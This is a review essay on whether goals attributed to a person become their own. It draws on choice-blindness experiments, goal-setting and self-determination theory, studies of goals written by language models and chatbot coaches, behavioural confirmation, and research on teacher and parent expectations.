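Almost none of the people who corrected an answer suspected the researchers of changing it. They usually thought they had misread the question, marked the wrong place or changed their mind. Their new mark was on average within about ten points of the original, so they often knew fairly well what they thought, even though they misunderstood where the wrong answer had come from.

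### Whether people notice and keep quiet

An experimenter who counts only spoken objections will miss people who notice that their choice was switched but are too embarrassed or indifferent to mention it. Those people would be complying with the experimenter rather than accepting the false report.

Researchers at the University of Tübingen looked for signs that people notice a switch without reporting it by measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, one in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and one in which 23 chose between faces. Their pupils widened when a computer showed them the wrong picture, whether or not they reported the switch. After learning about the manipulation, some identified switches that they had not reported.

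This contradicts the Lund researchers' own pupil measurements. Johansson and colleagues reported that pupils widened only when people detected a switch, and argued from this that the others had felt no discomfort, which favoured self-perception over cognitive dissonance. If the Tübingen result is right, that argument is much weaker. However, the Tübingen experiments involved eight switches in thirty rounds, which gave people more chances to become suspicious. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants were also guessing which picture had scored higher in a competition, so a switch gave them a false report of their guess rather than their taste. Only 11 of them provided pupil data for switches they never reported, even afterwards.

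*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides independent evidence for both sides. Fifty people compared pairs of answers written by an AI system, as paid raters do to help train such systems. When they had to justify their choice, the page sometimes showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. But nine of those 39 described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the chosen answer better than the one shown. The participants may not have cared much which answer was better, since they agreed with existing ratings of the same pairs only 56% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

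The later changes are hard to explain entirely by people noticing the false reports and saying nothing. In the first face experiment, people who noticed a switch kept to their original choice 82.5% of the time, and in the political experiments, people who corrected a false answer hardly changed their views. If those who accepted a false answer had privately noticed it, we might expect them to return to their real opinion too. But some may have stuck to the false answer a week later because they had defended it aloud and did not want to look inconsistent. An anonymous follow-up survey that seemed unrelated to the first would help rule this out.

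Other groups have confirmed that people often miss false reports of their choices, but fewer have tested the later effects. Taya and colleagues (2014) found that switching the faces people had chosen changed their preferences in the short term but not a week later. The Lund group found the week-long change in political attitudes and also ran the replication.

### Shallow opinions

Strandberg and colleagues reject the explanation that the participants never had real opinions about school administration or petrol tax. People with no opinion should have given scattered answers, but on average the unaltered answers stayed almost exactly the same for a week. The altered answers moved towards the false report and had not fully moved back a week later. The researchers conclude that an attitude can be stable in everyday life and still change when someone comes to believe they said something different.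 They also doubt that people should hold opinions so firmly that they would catch every alteration.

Participants repeated an opinion as long as the record of their answers stayed the same, and changed it when the record changed. This is good evidence that they weren't answering at random. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that an opinion rests on little more than a memory of having expressed it, since such an opinion would follow the record in the same way. A fifteen-year-old's idea of becoming a teacher might have just as little behind it, but could still lead them to a career in teaching.

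### From an answer to an aim

A person can favour state-run schools without adopting the goal of establishing them. None of these experiments tracked whether participants later joined a campaign, changed their spending or otherwise acted on their new answers.

An earlier Lund study, from 2013, came closest to testing whether people adopt a goal attributed to them. Before a Swedish general election, 162 people filled in a survey that compared their views with those of two rival coalitions. The researchers secretly changed some answers so that the total favoured the other side. According to Strandberg's thesis, 92% of participants accepted the false total, and 45% then moved their voting intention towards the coalition it favoured, though most of them did not switch sides. Voting for a party is something a person can set out to do, so this is better evidence about goals than a rating of petrol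 tax. But the participants stated their intentions straight after seeing the false total, and the study does not show how they voted.

A similar attempt in the United States had no such effect. During the 2016 campaign, the researchers asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve leadership traits, then moved many of the more partisan answers towards the middle. In a face-to-face experiment with 136 people, participants corrected only 12% of the changes, and 94% then explained why they were so open-minded. But their overall ratings of the candidates' competence did not differ from a control group's. An online version with 498 people did not change how much participants favoured either candidate.

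The Swedish survey told people which side their answers supported, whereas the American one altered only their views on particular traits. A false belief about a detail may not change the larger commitment it is supposed to support. If so, convincing a student that they enjoyed planning a lesson would not necessarily make them want to teach.

A false record is also a stronger form of attribution than most people encounter. A student can easily contradict an adult's remark about their goals, but has less reason to dispute what looks like their own answer from five minutes ago, so a remark probably has less effect than these experiments suggest. On the other hand, people in the experiments had just given a real answer that they might remember, while a student with no career in mind has no such answer. People also notice switches more often when they care about the outcome. Strandberg cites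 a study by Sommerville and McGowan in which children choosing between branded chocolates noticed 80% of switches.

One exposure followed by a week of normal life is a short trial compared with years of being told that one will be a teacher. The average change shrank between the two follow-ups, and two measurements are too few to tell whether it would have levelled off or disappeared. Sharot and colleagues found longer-lasting changes in a related experiment. Participants believed they had chosen between holiday destinations that flashed by too quickly to see, but only nonsense symbols had appeared. Some of the changes in how they rated the destinations lasted up to three years. But Johansson and colleagues note that such experiments generally produce small effects. A person can also rate a destination slightly higher for three years without ever planning to go there.

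## What turns an assigned goal into a person's own

In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended altered answers because they believed they were their own. More often, people know that a goal came from someone else, as when a manager sets a sales target, a doctor tells a patient to lose weight, or an adult tells a student "You want to be a teacher." Some people only go along with such goals, while others come to hold them as firmly as goals they chose themselves. Psychologists have studied the difference by measuring how hard people work towards a goal, why they pursue it, and whether it feels like theirs.

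### Why an assigned goal can work

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which holds that people achieve more with a specific, challenging goal than with a vague one, as long as they can attain it. The goal directs their attention and effort, keeps them going for longer and prompts them to look for a good strategy. A runner can get these benefits from a target time that a coach picked. But Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimized but Unowned* that, under the theory, the benefits depend on several conditions, and commitment is a central one. A runner who thinks the coach's target is pointless won't train for it. According to the theory, an assigned goal can work as well as a chosen one if the person commits to it.

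In the 1980s, researchers disagreed about how to get that commitment. Latham's experiments suggested that people did about equally well whether or not they had helped set their goal, while Miriam Erez's suggested that taking part mattered a great deal. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how the two tried to settle the matter in 1988. With Locke as mediator, they went through each other's studies, listed every difference that might explain the conflicting results, and designed four experiments to test them.

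Many differences between Latham's and Erez's studies could have explained their conflicting results. Latham had mostly used tasks that people thought important, including real jobs, while Erez had used simulated ones. Erez's participants had discussed their goals in groups of five or six, and they lived in Israel, where people may value group decisions more than people in the United States and Canada do. The two researchers also found that they gave different instructions, which published papers do not always include. Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part, told them which company had commissioned the work, and described the goal as "difficult but attainable". Erez's experimenters told people what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

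The instructions explained much of the conflict. When experimenters gave a reason for the goal ("tell and sell"), people who had no say in it were as committed and performed as well as people who had helped to set it. The other differences either had little effect or changed commitment but not performance. SIOP notes that some disagreements remained.

In one of Erez's earlier procedures, half of the participants set their own goals before the experimenter gave them new ones. They were less committed to the new goals than participants who had not first set their own, and the researchers suspected that they felt misled. The tutoring student with no career in mind has no earlier goal for the adult's remark to displace.

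A person can work hard towards an assigned goal without adopting it. Someone may do their best at a scheduling exercise because a polite researcher explained why it mattered, then never think about scheduling again. Researchers who measure performance on a task they run themselves can't easily tell such compliance from adoption.

When someone attributes a goal to a person, the reason they give is evidence that the person already has the goal. For example, an adult might tell a student, "You want to be a teacher, because you light up when a child finally understands." The student can check that evidence against their own memory, and may accept or reject the goal as a result. A manager who explains a sales target, by contrast, tells the staff why the target is worth reaching.

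### From outside pressure to a person's own reasons

Psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory concerns why people pursue their goals. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) used a questionnaire based on the theory to ask about four kinds of reason.

Suppose the student has applied for teacher training. If they applied because the adult expected it, their reason is external. If the adult has since moved away but the student would feel guilty about backing out, the reason is introjected, meaning the student now pressures themselves. If they have come to believe that teaching is worthwhile, the reason is identified. If they enjoy teaching itself, the reason is intrinsic.

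An outside goal becomes internalised as the person's reasons for pursuing it shift from external to identified, meaning that they come to see the goal as worthwhile. They don't have to enjoy it. A teacher can be convinced that marking essays is worthwhile and still hate doing it. People don't have to move through the kinds of reason in a fixed order, and they often have several at once. An identified reason is closer to what Kelman called internalisation than to what he called identification.

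The questionnaire combines the four kinds of reason into a score for self-concordance, or how well a goal fits the person's own interests and values. People rate each kind from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculate:

self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

A student who applied mainly to please the adult might give ratings of 2 for intrinsic, 2 for identified, 3 for introjected and 4 for external, for a score of −3. A year later, having come to value the work, they might give 3, 5, 2 and 2, for a score of +4. The goal came from the adult, but by this measure it has become more the student's own. The score doesn't distinguish a person who has strong reasons of every kind from one who has hardly any reason, because both get 0.

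### Three ways for a goal to be one's own

Chi and colleagues distinguish self-concordance from two related ideas, autonomous motivation and psychological ownership. Autonomous motivation is the experience of acting from one's own will rather than under pressure. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", which people develop by controlling the thing, putting themselves into it and getting to know it well.

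The three don't always occur together. Suppose the student loves helping children, and the adult hands them a finished five-year plan for becoming a teacher. The plan fits the student's values, so it is self-concordant, but it may still feel like the adult's plan. Another student decides on their own to clear out the garage by Sunday. They own that goal completely, even though it has little to do with their values. A third student may follow the adult's plan willingly, without feeling pressured, and still call it "your plan".

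In practice, researchers have trouble distinguishing the three. The self-concordance questionnaire is used to ask people why they are pursuing a goal, and a researcher would ask the same thing to find out whether their motivation is autonomous. A person who feels that a goal is theirs is also likely to say that it fits their values.

Chi and colleagues expect ownership to come first, because people begin to develop it while working out what the goal should be. Other research gives some support to the idea that this work matters. People value furniture more if they assembled it themselves, which researchers call the IKEA effect. In studies of writing with AI, people felt more ownership of the text when they had more influence over it or wrote longer prompts. Under the FIAT hypothesis, people instead come to own a goal by finding it in what they have already done. If that is enough, a person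 should be able to adopt a goal that someone else worked out for them, provided it makes sense of their past.

### Goals that a language model wrote

Chi and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. In early 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made any New Year's resolutions. Each participant wrote at least 100 words about where their time and energy had gone over the past year and what had been rewarding and frustrating. The instructions did not mention goals.

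The researchers then divided people at random into two groups. One group read a short description of SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other group, the language model GPT-5.2 generated three SMART goals of the same length from each person's reflection. The researchers told the model to write in the first person, "as if the user wrote them themselves". People in this group retyped the goals word for word, so that both groups did some typing.

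The AI-written goals were closer to inferred goals than to ordinary assignments, since the model drew them from each person's reflection on their own life. The first-person wording also implied that the person already had these goals. But the researchers asked the model to provide three suitable goals based on the reflection, not to work out what the person wanted.

By the SMART criteria, the model wrote much better goals. Another AI system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all 1,410 goals from 1 to 5, and the AI-written ones averaged 4.69, compared with 3.70 for those people wrote themselves. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found an even larger difference. But the criteria favour goals that a person can count and put a date on. Someone who cares about being a good father may lose something when his goal becomes two board games a week, a risk philosophers call value capture.

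People nevertheless preferred their own goals on almost every measure. The table gives average ratings out of 7, first from all 470 people and then from the 332 who returned after two weeks.

| Rating | Own goals, at first | AI-written goals, at first | Own goals, two weeks later | AI-written goals, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 5.67 | 4.35 |
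| Confidence of achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 5.22 | 4.55 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | Not asked | Not asked |

People felt less confident about the AI-written goals, even though they thought these goals were easier. Chi and colleagues had predicted that people would feel at least as confident about them, because the goals were better structured. The small difference in clarity could be due to chance.

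After two weeks, people wrote down what they remembered of their goals. Those who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately, even though the AI-written goals contained more numbers and dates to remember. The researchers then showed everyone their goals and asked whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each. Among people who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on two or more of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. On average, people reported acting on 1.95 goals if they had written their own and 1.43 if AI had written them.

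People given AI-written goals rated their ownership of them just above the middle of the scale on average, and their answers varied about twice as much as those in the other group. Some of them must have felt that the goals were largely their own. The FIAT hypothesis would predict that these were people whose reflections had already pointed clearly towards a goal, and it would be useful to check this.

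### Whether ownership explains the gap

Chi and colleagues argue that people lost motivation because they did not feel the goals were theirs. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, in this case ownership. People with AI-written goals scored about 2 points lower on ownership. Among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with a little over 0.6 points of commitment. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect through ownership of about 1.3 points, around 85% of the 1.5-point gap in commitment.

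The shares were similarly high, from 84% to 108%, for all five ratings the researchers analysed this way. A share above 100% means that the difference between the groups was slightly reversed among people who felt the same degree of ownership. How well a goal met the SMART criteria did not explain the differences in ownership, commitment, importance or confidence, but it did explain most of the difference in how hard people thought their goals were.

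These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers randomized who wrote the goals but not who felt ownership of them. If an AI gave someone who had only mentioned enjoying walks the goal of running a half marathon, they would probably rate it low on ownership, commitment and importance because it fit them poorly. The questions also overlap, and people answered them in one sitting. The researchers measured importance by asking whether a goal "reflects what I truly want", and ownership partly by asking whether people felt that the goals were their own.

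The later reports of action are a better test because people rated their ownership before they had a chance to act. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the difference between the groups in these reports, and the margin of error extended almost to zero. Either much of the gap in action has another explanation, or the ownership questions didn't measure part of what matters.

The loss of ownership was greatest among people who had scored low at the start on self-efficacy, their general confidence that they can do what they set out to do. The researchers estimate that this loss lowered commitment by 1.57 points among people well below average in self-efficacy and by 1.01 points among people well above average. They worry that the people who most need help with their goals would also lose the most by handing the job to an AI system, but they did not test who seeks such help.

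This seems to conflict with Swann and Ely's finding that other people's expectations tend to become self-fulfilling when a person is unsure of themselves. But someone can be unsure what they are like yet confident they could succeed at most things, or the reverse. The student with no career in mind may readily accept that they want to teach, but struggle to feel that the goal is theirs if they doubt they could do it.

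### Other explanations for the difference in action

Every participant in the experiment had goals, so the results cannot show whether AI-written goals were better than none. People without goals might have taken as many useful steps in those two weeks, or far fewer. If they had taken far fewer, that would suggest the AI-written goals helped, even if they helped less than goals people wrote themselves.

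People who wrote their own goals also had information about themselves that the model lacked. Someone who had already booked swimming lessons could write a goal about swimming and truthfully report two weeks later that they had acted on it. The researchers excluded people who had made New Year's resolutions, but not people who already had plans. Part of the gap may therefore come from better information about what people were already going to do, rather than from writing the goals themselves.

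The group with AI-written goals also could not reject a goal, change its wording or ask why the model had picked it. They were therefore more like Erez's participants, who heard only what score to reach, than like Latham's. In the joint experiments by Latham, Erez and Locke, goals that experimenters assigned could work well when people got a reason for them, though Chi and colleagues say that goal-setting theory assumes people set their own goals. The new results fit the theory better than Chi and colleagues suggest, because the people with AI-written goals were less committed and, according to the theory, a goal has little effect without commitment.

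A study could test this by giving a third group the same goals with an explanation, such as "You wrote that evenings with your sister were the best part of the year." If the explanation closed most of the gap, having a reason for a goal would matter more than having written it.

Chi and colleagues argue that making people retype the goals should, if anything, have reduced the difference, because retyping took some effort. But copying roughly a hundred words of someone else's text can also be irritating, and people who resent it may rate the goals lower.

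They also knew that an AI system had written the goals. Asked to rate their authorship of the goals from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 36, compared with 95 in the other group. Some may have taken "I feel like these are *my* goals" as a question about who wrote the text. Others may distrust AI, and might have felt more ownership of the same words from a friend. An experimenter could separate the effect of writing a goal from the effect of knowing who wrote it by using a technique from the choice-blindness studies. People would write their own goals, and the experimenter would secretly replace one with a goal from the model. If people who missed the change pursued that goal as eagerly as the ones they had written, believing that one wrote a goal would matter more than actually writing it.

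People reported their own actions. A person who has written "I will call my mother every Sunday" may be embarrassed to admit that they haven't, and may count a text message as a concrete action. It is easier to admit ignoring a goal that came from a machine. This could widen the reported gap between the two groups even if they behaved the same way.

Two weeks is also a short time to internalise a goal. The average rating for ownership of AI-written goals was 4.19 at first and 4.23 later, so people showed no sign of gradually adopting the goals or growing more detached from them. Most of the change was among people who wrote their own goals, whose ownership fell by about 0.4 points. Commitment followed a similar pattern. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller fall among people with AI-written goals to a floor effect, meaning their ratings were already too low to drop much. This is hard to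 accept, since the average was above the middle of the scale. More likely, people start out too enthusiastic about goals they have just written and then calm down.

### Chatbots that leave the writing to the user

A system can also help people with goals they have chosen themselves. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in December 2024 with 543 people in the UK. Each person picked a goal, such as getting a promotion or learning to program, and one of five chatbots helped them word it and plan a first action. The simplest chatbot was little more than a form, and another took people through fixed steps. The other three used the language model GPT-4o to offer examples, ask follow-up questions when something was missing, or do both.

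The follow-up questions made people's goals more specific. On a specificity scale from 0 to 4, goals averaged 2.15 with the form, 2.74 with the fixed steps, 3.41 with the questions and 3.62 with the chatbot that had every feature. Adding only examples to the fixed steps did not make goals more specific.

More specific goals did not make people more determined. People who used the full chatbot expressed a weaker intention to carry out their planned action than people who used the form, and their average commitment was lower (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.22). Schimpf and colleagues write in their discussion that the more sophisticated chatbots reduced commitment, but in their own test of the overall effect, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

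They suggest that people may have felt less free once the chatbot began to press them for details, or may have realised how much work the goal would take. The second would be useful, because someone who says they want to run a marathon may find, when asked which mornings they will train, that they only liked the idea. In Gollwitzer's terms, the questions may lead people who had committed to a goal to go back to weighing it up as a wish. Nobody followed the participants up, so it is unclear whether those with weaker intentions did less.

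The study of an AI career coach by Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné did include a follow-up. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to set three goals in one of three ways. One group first talked for about 20 minutes to "Leon", a coach running on the language model Claude Sonnet. Another first answered written questions on much the same topics, and the third just typed in their goals. The analysis two weeks later included 323 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their progress at 3.45 on average with the coach, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no help.

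The coach therefore did better than no help, but not clearly better than a list of questions. The second comparison may slightly understate the coach's benefit. People given the questions had to spend at least 20 minutes on them, and 53 gave up at that stage, so those who stayed may have been unusually persistent.

The coach made people feel more accountable. For example, they agreed more strongly than either other group that the system would hold them to their goal. Self-concordance was about the same in all three groups, and it did not predict who made progress. The coach may have worked like the powerful speaker in Kelman's experiment, by making people feel that someone would check on them. If so, their extra effort could fade once they stop expecting a check. Across the three groups, the feeling of accountability had already weakened somewhat after two weeks.

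Leon's instructions were to help with careers, but not to push goals on people who cared more about something else. About 40% of the goals people set with Leon had nothing to do with work, compared with 11% to 13% in the other groups. Within Leon's group, people with at least one non-work goal had higher self-concordance. This doesn't prove that the freedom to change the subject caused the difference, because people who raise other priorities may already know better what they want.

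No experiment has yet compared goals that a system wrote with goals that it only helped people improve, using similar participants and the same follow-up. Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and let the AI suggest changes. Their results make this a reasonable guess, but they tested only the two extremes.

### When software writes "I"

An AI system can attribute a goal to someone by writing it into their own story. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account more constructively, still in the first person. One student had described a week that felt out of control, and GPT-4o's version included the sentence "I am committed to improving my time management skills and decision-making abilities."

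On five-point scales, people rated the rewritten text an average of 1.29 points lower than the original for how well it matched their current self, and 1.93 points lower for ownership. But they rated it 0.61 points higher for how well it matched the person they hoped to be, and most felt less negative after reading it.

The loss of ownership is unsurprising because people were comparing their own writing with text they had watched a machine change. No group reread its original text or received a rewrite from a person, so some of the improvement in mood may have come from writing about the problem and letting a little time pass. The interviews are more informative about how people respond to an aim they never expressed but that is presented in their own voice.

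The text encouraged some participants. One read it aloud and said it sounded like "me affirming those things—like, I will do this". Another said it made clearer "the person that I want to be". In self-determination theory's terms, these people may have recognised an identified reason they had not put into words, or started to form one. Nobody checked whether they later managed their time better.

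Others objected most strongly to the sentences that committed them to something. One person asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another objected to the word "commit" because they did not feel confident enough to say it aloud. A participant whose visa kept them from visiting their family called the suggestion that they could find ways to stay connected "empty talk". People similarly dismissed advertisers' labels that had no plausible link to their past.

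Several participants said they would accept the same ideas more easily from a voice that addressed them as "you". A student who hears "You want to be a teacher" can still disagree, or can say "Yes, I suppose I do" and so begin to make the goal their own. When the software writes "I want to be a teacher", it answers for the student. Some participants edited the text to give their own answer, for instance by softening a promise into something they could honestly say.

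## Whether an attributed goal lasts

Strandberg and colleagues followed political attitudes for one week, and Chi and colleagues followed goals for two weeks. Entering a career takes years, so these studies were too short to show whether a student who feels at sixteen that teaching is their own plan will still have that plan at twenty.

If the tutoring student still plans to teach five years after the adult's remark, that could have several explanations. Other people may have kept attributing the goal to the student. The student's only qualification may now be in teaching. Or the student may now hold the goal, and would pursue it even if nobody attributed it to them and they were qualified for other work.

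Researchers could tell these apart by removing one support at a time. Moving to a city where the student knows nobody would remove the first, and an equally easy way into nursing would offset the second. A student who holds the goal should carry on in both cases, and should look for another course if their college closes the one they are on. But people also give up goals they hold, so a student who drops the goal may still have held it for a while.

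### A new partner who has not heard the label

In *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) examined what happens once the person who made an attribution is gone. They were studying behavioural confirmation, in which someone who expects certain behaviour from another person acts in ways that draw it out. They put 108 male students at the University of Minnesota into groups of three strangers. In each group, one man, the target, played a reaction-time game against the other two, one after the other. The players also took turns using a "noise weapon" to distract their opponent with noise at one of six levels, from inoffensive to very irritating.

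Before the first game, each target's opponent read a questionnaire that the researchers had written but that he thought the target had filled in. Half of the opponents read about a cruel, aggressive man who loved contact sports, and the other half read about a kind, cooperative one who enjoyed sailing and writing poetry. Of the men who expected a hostile target, 61% chose noise levels that averaged in the upper half of the scale, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. Targets who received louder noise chose louder noise in return.

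Snyder and Swann also varied how the targets explained their own behaviour. They told half the targets that the noise a person chooses depends mostly on what type of person he is, and the other half that it depends on how the opponent behaves. After the first game, each target answered questions worded to reinforce the explanation he had heard. He then played against a second man, who knew nothing about him or the first game.

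| What the target heard that noise levels depend on | What the first opponent expected | Target's average noise level against the first opponent | Target's average noise level against the new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's personality | Hostile man | 4.12 | 4.30 |
| The player's personality | Gentle man | 3.17 | 2.70 |
| The opponent's behaviour | Hostile man | 3.92 | 3.35 |
| The opponent's behaviour | Gentle man | 3.02 | 3.77 |

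Against the first opponent, the false description raised the target's noise level by about 0.9, whichever explanation he had heard. Against the new opponent, the difference grew to 1.6 among targets who had heard that noise reflects personality, but there was no reliable difference among those who had heard a different explanation. The same pattern appeared in the opening block of the second game, when the target had the noise weapon and the new opponent had not yet had a chance to provoke him. The false description also affected the opinions of the new opponents, who had never read it, because they rated each target's aggressiveness in line with how he played.

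Bem's theory would predict this result, because a man learns little about himself if he thinks he used loud noise only because his opponent did. An adult who says "You want to be a teacher" attributes a goal to the student and also implies that the student's own wishes explain the tutoring. That explanation may help the attribution carry over to new situations.

Snyder and Swann concluded that some targets had become "truly hostile persons", which is too strong. The second game followed soon after the first, with the same weapon. The experiment measured behaviour, and a man can choose loud noise to win, without wishing to hurt anyone. The researchers did not ask the targets whether they now thought of themselves as hostile, partly because they feared that more questions would give the manipulation away. A simpler explanation is that the men were following their instructions. Those given the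 instructions about personality were told that people do best with a strategy that suits them, and a man who followed this advice would play everyone the same way. The others were advised to take account of the opponent's strategy, which would mean starting afresh with each new opponent. Each row of the table also represents only nine men.

### Pupils whom teachers expect to bloom

Schools offer a longer test, because pupils spend a year with one teacher and then move on to another. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published an experiment in which they picked pupils at random and told teachers that these pupils were "late bloomers" who would make dramatic gains in IQ that year. As Jussim recounts, these pupils gained more than their classmates, especially in the earlier grades.

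Some of the scores are hard to believe. The average IQ is 100, but one child went from 17 to 110 and another from 113 to 211. If five children with gains like these are excluded, the difference between the "bloomers" and the other pupils disappears. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no benefit.

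Only about a third of later attempts to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy succeeded. Critics concluded that the effect was unreliable, while defenders replied that chance alone would produce a success rate of about 5%. This comparison is fair only if researchers publish their failures as readily as their successes. In 1978, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin combined 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30. Jussim accepts this as proof that self-fulfilling prophecies occur, but thinks that any effect on intelligence is usually quite small.

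Raudenbush (1984) pooled the IQ experiments and found larger effects in grades 1 and 2 than in grades 3 to 6, and unexpectedly found larger effects again in grade 7. Jussim points out that in many of these studies, grade 7 was the first year of junior high school, so the pupils most affected may be those in unfamiliar surroundings rather than the youngest. The experiments also work better early in the school year, because teachers who already know their pupils are harder to mislead. An adult's remark about a student's future may likewise have the most influence just after the student has changed schools, when neither of them has much evidence against it.

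Teachers normally form their expectations without being deceived by researchers, so other studies measure what teachers expect early in the year and how pupils do at the end of it, adjusting for earlier achievement, family background and often motivation. These studies typically find that if two pupils are alike in everything the researchers measured, but the teacher's expectation for one is a standard deviation higher, that pupil finishes the year 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations ahead. On a test where about two-thirds of pupils score within ten points of the average, that is a lead of one to two points.

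Even these figures may be too high. In a later review of the classroom studies, Jussim calculates an average effect of 0.17 if every study counts equally, but 0.07 if larger studies count for more. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects (a correlation of −0.71). Jussim thinks this is because small studies give more erratic results, and journals mostly publish the ones that happen to find a large effect.

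### How much of the link is accuracy

Teachers' expectations predict pupils' achievement mainly because they are accurate. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the link, and self-fulfilling prophecies for the rest. Accuracy accounts for only about half of the link with grades, because teachers award the grades themselves and may mark the same essay more generously when they expect it to be good.

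It is hard to separate accuracy from influence exactly. A teacher may notice that a pupil has started reading for pleasure, which last year's test scores would not show. If the pupil then does well, an analysis that adjusts only for those scores will count the teacher's good observation as influence. Adjusting for the scores can also hide some influence, because they may partly reflect the expectations of last year's teacher.

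The effects are larger than average for some pupils. Jussim reports unusually strong self-fulfilling prophecies among African American pupils, pupils from lower social classes and pupils with a history of low achievement. According to the encyclopedia entry, high expectations help pupils more than low ones harm them, but the evidence on this is unclear according to the review of classroom studies.

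All of this research concerns achievement, and a pupil who learns more because the teacher set harder work has not necessarily adopted a new goal. Jussim's estimates of accuracy may not apply to goals either. A teacher who misjudges a pupil's arithmetic will soon see the mistake in test results, but no test shows what a fifteen-year-old wants to do with their life. Adults may therefore be wrong about goals more often than about ability, and take longer to find out.

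### Fading at school, building up at home

Small effects could still matter if they added up. Suppose a first-grade teacher's high expectations put a pupil 0.15 standard deviations ahead. If each later teacher noticed the lead, expected more of the pupil and so added another 0.15, the pupil would be 0.9 standard deviations ahead by the end of sixth grade. If the lead instead halved each year and no teacher added to it, almost nothing would be left by then.

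In *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, Jussim finds it so plausible both that the effects of expectations accumulate over time and that they fade that the question can be settled only with data. Of the four classroom studies that have tested this, including Rosenthal and Jacobson's, all found at least some sign of fading and none found accumulation. Several teachers who expect the same thing in the same year can probably add to one another's influence, but Jussim argues that the usual estimates of the effect, 0.1 to 0.2, already include this.

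A pupil's next teacher is a little like the second opponent in Snyder and Swann's experiment. If the effect fades with the new teacher, it probably depended on how the old one treated the pupil. But a lead in test scores can also shrink because classmates eventually learn the same material. For example, a girl whose second-grade teacher convinced her she would be a scientist might lose her lead in arithmetic by fifth grade and still want to be one.

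Unlike most teachers, parents stay with the same child for years. Iowa State University's *ISU psychologists find mother's self-fulfilling prophecy influences child's alcohol use* describes a study in which Stephanie Madon and colleagues analysed data from 775 mothers in Iowa and their adolescent children. Mothers rated how likely their child was to drink regularly as a teenager, and to accept or refuse a drink from a friend at a party. The researchers separately estimated each child's likelihood of drinking from factors such as the child's past drinking and their friends' drinking. They treated the gap between this estimate and the mother's belief as her error.

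Year after year, some mothers overestimated how likely their child was to drink, and others underestimated it. In seventh grade, the two groups of children already drank different amounts. The difference had doubled by eighth grade and tripled by tenth, and the researchers attribute this growth to the cumulative effect of the mothers' beliefs.

These children faced the same mistaken belief every year, while pupils change teachers, so this result need not contradict the classroom studies. Adults' expectations may often be this stable. *A Longitudinal Study of the Simultaneous Influence of Mothers' and Teachers' Educational Expectations* (2009) followed 426 low-income young people in cities and found that adults' expectations of them were stable over three years. Madon's result is therefore evidence of what happens when someone keeps up an attribution. It doesn't show whether a child would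 go on drinking more if the mother changed her mind.

Madon's study has the same problem as the classroom research, because a mother knows things about her child that a questionnaire doesn't measure. She may have seen, for example, how much her son admires a hard-drinking cousin. In that case, what the researchers count as her error may be a good forecast, and the gap may widen simply because he gets old enough to follow the cousin's example. Jussim considers the evidence from outside classrooms too inconsistent to support any general conclusion.

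Madon, Guyll and colleagues (2008), in *The Mediation of Mothers' Self-Fulfilling Effects on Their Children's Alcohol Use*, investigated how a mother's belief about her child's drinking might influence it. According to Iowa State University's *Iowa State study finds mom's beliefs may impact their kids' alcohol use* (2008), children whose mothers overestimated their future drinking came to see themselves as likely to drink, and later drank more. The researchers found a little evidence that children copied their friends, whom their mothers may have helped to choose, but none that children adopted their mothers' views about whether teenage drinking was acceptable.

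So these children may have come to predict their own drinking, and that prediction could affect how they behaved at a party where their mothers were absent. But a teenager can expect to drink at parties because everyone does, without wanting to. This fits Velleman's view of expectations better than the FIAT hypothesis. The mothers' answers were confidential, so the children must have picked up their mothers' beliefs in some other way, perhaps from warnings or curfews.

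### Parents' expectations and children's own plans

Snyder and Swann measured behaviour, the teacher studies measured achievement, and Madon's team measured drinking and children's predictions about it. None of these researchers asked people what they wanted. Studies of educational plans come closer to measuring goals, because a person can aim to finish a degree.

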